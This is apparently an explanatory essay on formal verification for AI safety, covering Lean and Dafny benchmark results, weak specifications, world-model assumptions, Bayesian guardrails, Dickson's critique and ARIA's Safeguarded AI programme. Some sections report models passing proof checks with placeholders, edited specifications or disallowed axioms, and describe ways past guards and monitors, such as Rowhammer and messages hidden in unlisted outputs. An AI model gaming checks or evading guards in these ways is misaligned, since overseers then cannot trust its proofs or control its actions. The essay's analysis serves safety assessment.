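Scores have since risen quickly. In CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, a model must write the specification, the program and its proof. Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard* lists one complete solution by Claude 3.7. In 2026, Sosso and colleagues reported that Claude Code had nearly saturated the benchmark. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent using Claude Opus 5 that solved 100 of 100 software-verification tasks in Lean under the benchmark's rules, at a reported cost of $111.

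On DafnyBench, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later, and at least one model solved 96% of the tasks. These tasks are easier than writing verified programs from scratch, because the program already exists and the model only has to add hints for the solver. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) accordingly lists DafnyBench under program repair, separately from benchmarks for writing verified programs.

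Formal proofs in mathematics have become cheap too. By 29 October 2026, four systems had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), the cheapest at 56 cents per problem. Earlier that month, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, The Next Web reported. A Lean proof saves reviewers from having to check every argument, but they still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim.

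### When a valid proof supports the wrong claim

A model can sometimes pass a check without proving anything. It may leave a placeholder where the proof should be, replace the requirement with one that is always true, or assume something false, from which any statement follows. Bursuc and colleagues reject outputs that contain known tricks and prevent the model from editing the specification.

Extra axioms are harder to notice. For instance, a Lean proof may assume that the compiler calculated a result correctly, which means people have to trust the compiler too. Excluding solutions that used disallowed axioms lowered the FORALL agent's score from 100 to 96 with Claude Opus 5 and from 100 to 89 with Claude Fable 5.

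A specification can also be too weak. If the addition task required only that the result consist of zeros and ones, a program that always returned 0 would satisfy it. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. In nearly a quarter of the sample, the proof did not establish what the task's original author intended. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they may be more common among the successes than in the benchmark as a whole.

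Reviewers have several ways to catch such errors:

- They can run the verified program on ordinary tests. *AxDafny* (2026) does this by converting verified programs to Python. A single test that 3 + 1 = 4 would expose the program that always returns 0.
- They can submit a deliberately wrong program. If it passes, the specification is too weak.
- They can check that the assumptions are possible. If a program has to work only for numbers that are both even and odd, every program passes.
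- They can compare each formal requirement with the original description. Bursuc and colleagues used language models and people for this, and some errors still got through.

Tests work best if the model never sees them, because otherwise it could write a program that passes those tests and little else. Researchers may have to discard specifications if too many are doubtful. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) kept three sets of Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark and excluded six because of their specifications.

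All of these methods rely on people knowing the right answer in at least some cases, as they do for addition. For alignment, reviewers could write examples of clearly acceptable and clearly harmful behaviour, but not for tasks they don't understand.

### How far cheaper proofs help

For ordinary code, easier proof search moves much of the difficulty to the specification. This is progress, because a specification is usually shorter than the program and people can discuss it without reading the proof. But a bad specification can also do more damage, since a search that can prove almost anything will quickly find a design that exploits the mistake.

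Proof itself is still an obstacle for large networks. A better prover can find a short proof that people have missed, but it can't help if every proof is too long to write down. Training networks to be easier to verify may help more, but it makes them somewhat less capable.

A search can avoid part of this problem by leaving the network unverified and verifying a guard around it, like the shields in reinforcement learning. The length of the proof then doesn't depend on the size of the network. Language models can already write and verify many small programs, so this is feasible for rules such as "never spend more than $100" or "never delete a file". But the guard can't detect manipulative messages unless it contains another network to classify them, and that network would need its own proof.

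## Judging whether a proof about a model holds in the world

A proof that a guard never lets an agent spend more than $100 is about a program, and it assumes that the bank processes each payment only once. If the bank's software processes a payment twice, the customer can lose more than $100 even though the proof is correct. Every certificate depends on assumptions like this, so anyone who relies on one needs to know what its assumptions are and what happens if they are false.

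### The three parts and their levels

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for systems whose quantitative safety guarantee comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. They also set conditions that ordinary software verification lacks. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should be conservative where it can't be exact.

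They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
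| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | A formally verified simplification of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Attacks that also use internal states |
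| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Tests that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof that people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but a good verifier can't make up for a poor world model. A level 10 proof about a level 1 model only proves something about a simulator that nobody understands. For the ten-step machine, the page of arithmetic is at level 10, but the table of harm rates reaches level 3 at best, and only if experts have audited it.

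People are especially hard to model, even if the world model only has to list what a person might do. For example, the model might include a pedestrian walking in any direction at up to two metres per second. If that means she could step in front of a car at any moment, the car may be provably safe only while parked.

### The ten-step machine with the wrong harm rate

The best fixed plan for the ten-step machine had two fast steps and a 4.7% chance of harm, assuming that a fast step causes harm 2% of the time. If the real rate is 4%, the chance of harm is

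1 − 0.96² × 0.999⁸ = 8.6%

The plan breaks the 5% limit, but its certificate is still a correct proof about the original model.

A designer who doubts the 2% figure can plan against a set of models, accepting only plans that meet the limit at every rate from 2% to 4%. Here the highest rate is always the worst, so the verifier only has to check 4%.

| Fast steps | Risk if the rate is 2% | Risk if the rate is 4% | Planned output |
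|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 11 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 8.6% | 12 |

Only one fast step is now allowed. This caution reduces output by one unit, even if the rate was 2% all along. Wider sets reduce output further. If the harm rate for careful steps could also be as high as 0.5%, only the all-careful plan would pass, and at 0.6% no plan would. The proof also offers no protection if the true rates fall outside the set. If fast steps cause harm 5% of the time, the plan with one fast step has a 5.9% risk.

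In larger models, a planner can work backwards from the end and assume the worst possibility for each state and action. Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case, while continuing to learn.

Averaging over the models is less cautious. If the designer thinks there is a 5% chance that the rate is 4%, and otherwise it is 2%, the plan with two fast steps has an average risk of 4.9% and passes. It would fail if the chance of the 4% rate were above about 7%, so the result depends on a probability that somebody has to justify.

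Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a model that may be wrong in unspecified ways. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a requirement proved in it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but 37% for a thousand. A 95% guarantee over a million steps needs an ε of about one in 20 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a model of human behaviour.

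A search makes model errors more dangerous because it favours designs whose risks the model underestimates. Suppose the machine has 100 settings for fast work, all with a true harm rate of 4%, and engineers test each setting 50 times. By luck, about 13 settings will cause no harm in the tests. If the engineers put the measured rates into the world model, the search will choose one of those settings and prove that ten fast steps are harmless, when the real risk is about 34%. Using a cautious upper limit for each rate would prevent this, because 50 harmless trials are compatible with a rate as high as 5.8%, a rate that would rule out even one fast step.

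### Limiting risk when nobody knows the true model

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues study a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action as the agent runs. The guardrail assigns probabilities to many theories of the world and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Because the true theory is unknown, the guardrail searches for theories that are still plausible but predict a lot of harm.

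A simple version of the argument relies, like Cohen and Hutter's proof about their pessimistic agent, on the fact that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its starting probability:

1. If the true theory started with a probability of at least p, then with probability at least 1 − δ it always stays at or above δ · p.
2. The guardrail keeps every theory at or above that threshold and finds the highest risk that any of them predicts for the proposed action.
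3. If the true theory is among them, the true risk can't be higher than this maximum. The guardrail blocks the action if the maximum is above the permitted limit.

Suppose the harm rate of a fast step is 2%, 4% or 20% under three theories whose current probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%. The average risk is only 2.4%. With p = 10% and δ = 5%, the probability threshold is 0.5%, so the guardrail must still include the 20% theory. If the harm limit is 5% per step, the guardrail blocks fast steps until further evidence lowers that theory's probability below the threshold.

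The bound requires the true theory to be on the list. A longer list makes this more likely but lowers the threshold. With a billion equally likely theories, the guardrail has to include theories with a probability as low as one in 20 billion, and some of those will probably predict disaster from almost any action.

The calculation is also usually too large to do exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to sample theories according to their probability, and expect the error to shrink with more training. But the error may still be large today, and a sampler will rarely produce the unlikely, alarming theories that the bound depends on. Bengio and colleagues leave practical guardrails as an open problem.

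### The agent's own hardware

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, which they call embedded agency. This also creates a problem for certificates, because the computer that runs the agent is part of that world too. The proof therefore assumes that the computer runs the program correctly, that the agent affects the world only through the listed actions, and that the world affects the agent only through the listed observations.

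All of these assumptions can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. This lets the program change data that, according to the proof, it never touches. An agent may also have outputs that nobody listed, such as the timing of its replies or a message hidden in an unimportant detail of an engineering drawing.

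A more detailed world model can include the computer, but not every detail of the world, because the model has to fit on a computer in that world. The choice of what to leave out is therefore another assumption.

One remedy is to verify the hardware too. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to start with simple components, such as sensors and memory chips, whose behavior has been proved from physics, and combine them into larger verified systems. A sensor could erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. This would protect against many physical attacks, but people would still need to know that the factory built the component the proof describes.

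### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification won't provide strong protection against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for design errors, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

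Dickson thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The starting conditions would also be hard to measure. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

He accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon supply the models and data. Proof-writing has since improved rapidly, as the recent Lean results show, but that doesn't resolve his concern about models. His last objection is that people can't easily match a proof to a physical machine. A laboratory can't tell by looking whether its DNA synthesiser has the circuits described in the proof, and a chatbot's users can't inspect the server.

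### How the proponents reply

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks Tegmark and Omohundro's strongest claims and treats the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as equivalent. A DNA synthesiser could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens without anyone simulating a body. A co-author of the proposal goes further in a comment under a later post, suggesting that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and the machine refuse all others.

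Parts of the paper support each side. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, but one of their worked examples would limit the risk of any harmful use of a sequence, using a model that relates molecular structure to disease. Dickson's objection is strong against that example but weak against the list, because the list leaves the biology to the board, whose judgement the proof doesn't cover.

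Dickson says that advocates hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that advocates need only a quantifiable limit on the risk. This is a fair correction, but proving a limit of 1% requires just as much trust in the world model as proving a limit of zero.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, replies more generally in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50" can be true without specifying the temperature. A *sound overapproximation* is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. For the ten-step machine, a range of 2% to 4% is sound if the true rate is within it. A range of 0% to 100% is always sound, but no plan with a fast step could pass.

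The main question is whether anyone can build a model that is both sound and narrow enough to be useful when people are involved. One commenter on Ammann's post asks for a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it. That is hard to provide because a set covering every way a person might respond to a persuasive message would include harmful responses, so the verifier would have to reject any agent that can talk freely.

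Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the claim that the world is too complicated to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out elaborate plans, and they argue that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be too. But a model good enough to plan an attack may not be good enough for verification, because a verifier has to cover every route to harm, not just one that works. People might also be unable to understand the AI's own model.

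A stronger argument for formal models is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes them explicit. A million safe test miles by a self-driving car are evidence of a low failure rate only if future conditions are similar, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A formal model can be wrong about this too, but a regulator can at least find the assumption and challenge it.

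Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of methods, but that many papers claim too much. A commenter on Ammann's post calls the programme "vaporware" and complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but near-future AI to show that they are important. Another commenter replies that the paper is less than a year old and that funded projects will test it.

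The guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and monitoring can check that. Monitoring is therefore useful even if the guarantee is real, contrary to what the first of these commenters says. Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to compare observations with the model and hand control to a trustworthy backup when the two don't match. They also suggest verifying the system for a limited period, after which it must be verified again or move to a safe state.

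A monitor is most useful if it detects a problem before harm occurs. Suppose the monitor for the ten-step machine only counts accidents. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% harm rate from a 2% rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs to observe about 400 fast steps. At the higher rate, about 16 of those steps would cause harm. A temperature sensor could give an earlier warning if overheating is the cause, but the designers have to know in advance that it is.

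### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, with a verifying "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

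One strand would have given £18 million to a non-profit to develop the AI itself. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, while selecting the recipient. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that the selection would probably not have produced a winner.

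The programme published a new thesis in May 2026, when Ammann was director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

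The first application is cybersecurity. An earlier US military research programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have been expensive for large systems, and Ammann hopes AI will make them cheaper as AI-assisted attacks make them more necessary. ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system, which directly tests whether the proofs hold outside the model.

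ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI and international politics, so the change isn't evidence that guarantees for advanced AI are impossible. But the programme is starting with cybersecurity, where critics think formal methods work best. Much of the relevant world there is other software, which engineers can read and model exactly. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. She suggests that verification of some scientific models may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness.

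In the thesis, Ammann also addresses a problem that Dickson raised. She writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them, and lists methods that might help, including cryptographic proofs and supply-chain security. As AI produces more of the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need better tools for auditing those.

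### What a safety case adds

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which can include test results, expert judgement and operating rules as well as proofs.

A safety case for the ten-step machine might argue as follows:

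- With one fast step, the chance of harm per run is at most 4.9% if fast steps cause harm at most 4% of the time. The evidence is a proof.
- The rate is at most 4%. The evidence could be 74 fast steps in a row without harm, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.
- The machine runs the verified plan. The evidence is an inspection of the installed software and a lock on the speed control.
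- The tests resemble normal use. The evidence is a maintenance rule and a limit on the temperature of the room.

This is a weaker standard than a proof because no procedure can check the whole argument. People have to judge it, and they may be persuaded by an argument that is wrong. But it also covers more than a proof does, since only the first item is mathematical and any of the others could make the machine dangerous.

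Proofs and safety cases suit different stages of a search. A sound verifier is better for filtering millions of candidates, because some unsafe ones would probably persuade a human judge or a language model. People can then prepare a safety case for the one design they intend to use, with the proof as part of the evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call for safety cases with quantified guarantees based on theory, tests or both.

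### Questions for an assessor

Someone assessing a claim that an AI system is provably safe should ask:

1. What exactly does the theorem state? The assessor should try to think of a harmful design that would also satisfy it.
2. How long does the guarantee last, and how many copies does it cover? If a machine has a 5% chance of harm per run, the chance of at least one harmful run in 20 is 64%.
3. What does the proof assume about the world, and what is the evidence for each assumption? If it assumes nothing, the theorem is probably only about the program's outputs.
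4. How wrong can each number be before the guarantee fails? For the plan with two fast steps, the harm rate can rise from 2% to only about 2.14%. With one fast step, it can rise to about 4.14%.
5. Did the developers test the chosen design on fresh data? If the search used the same data as the world model, it may have selected a design because of an error in those data.
6. What checked the proof? The assessor needs to know which axioms and software to trust, and whether the proof accounts for rounding.
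7. Is the running system the one in the proof? A software update, a different chip or a new connection to the internet may invalidate the answer.
8. How will the operators discover that an assumption has failed, and will they have time to act? The backup system needs its own evidence of safety.
9. Has an independent team attacked the deployed system, and could it use methods that the world model leaves out? If the attackers had to respect the model's assumptions, their failure says little about whether those assumptions are true.
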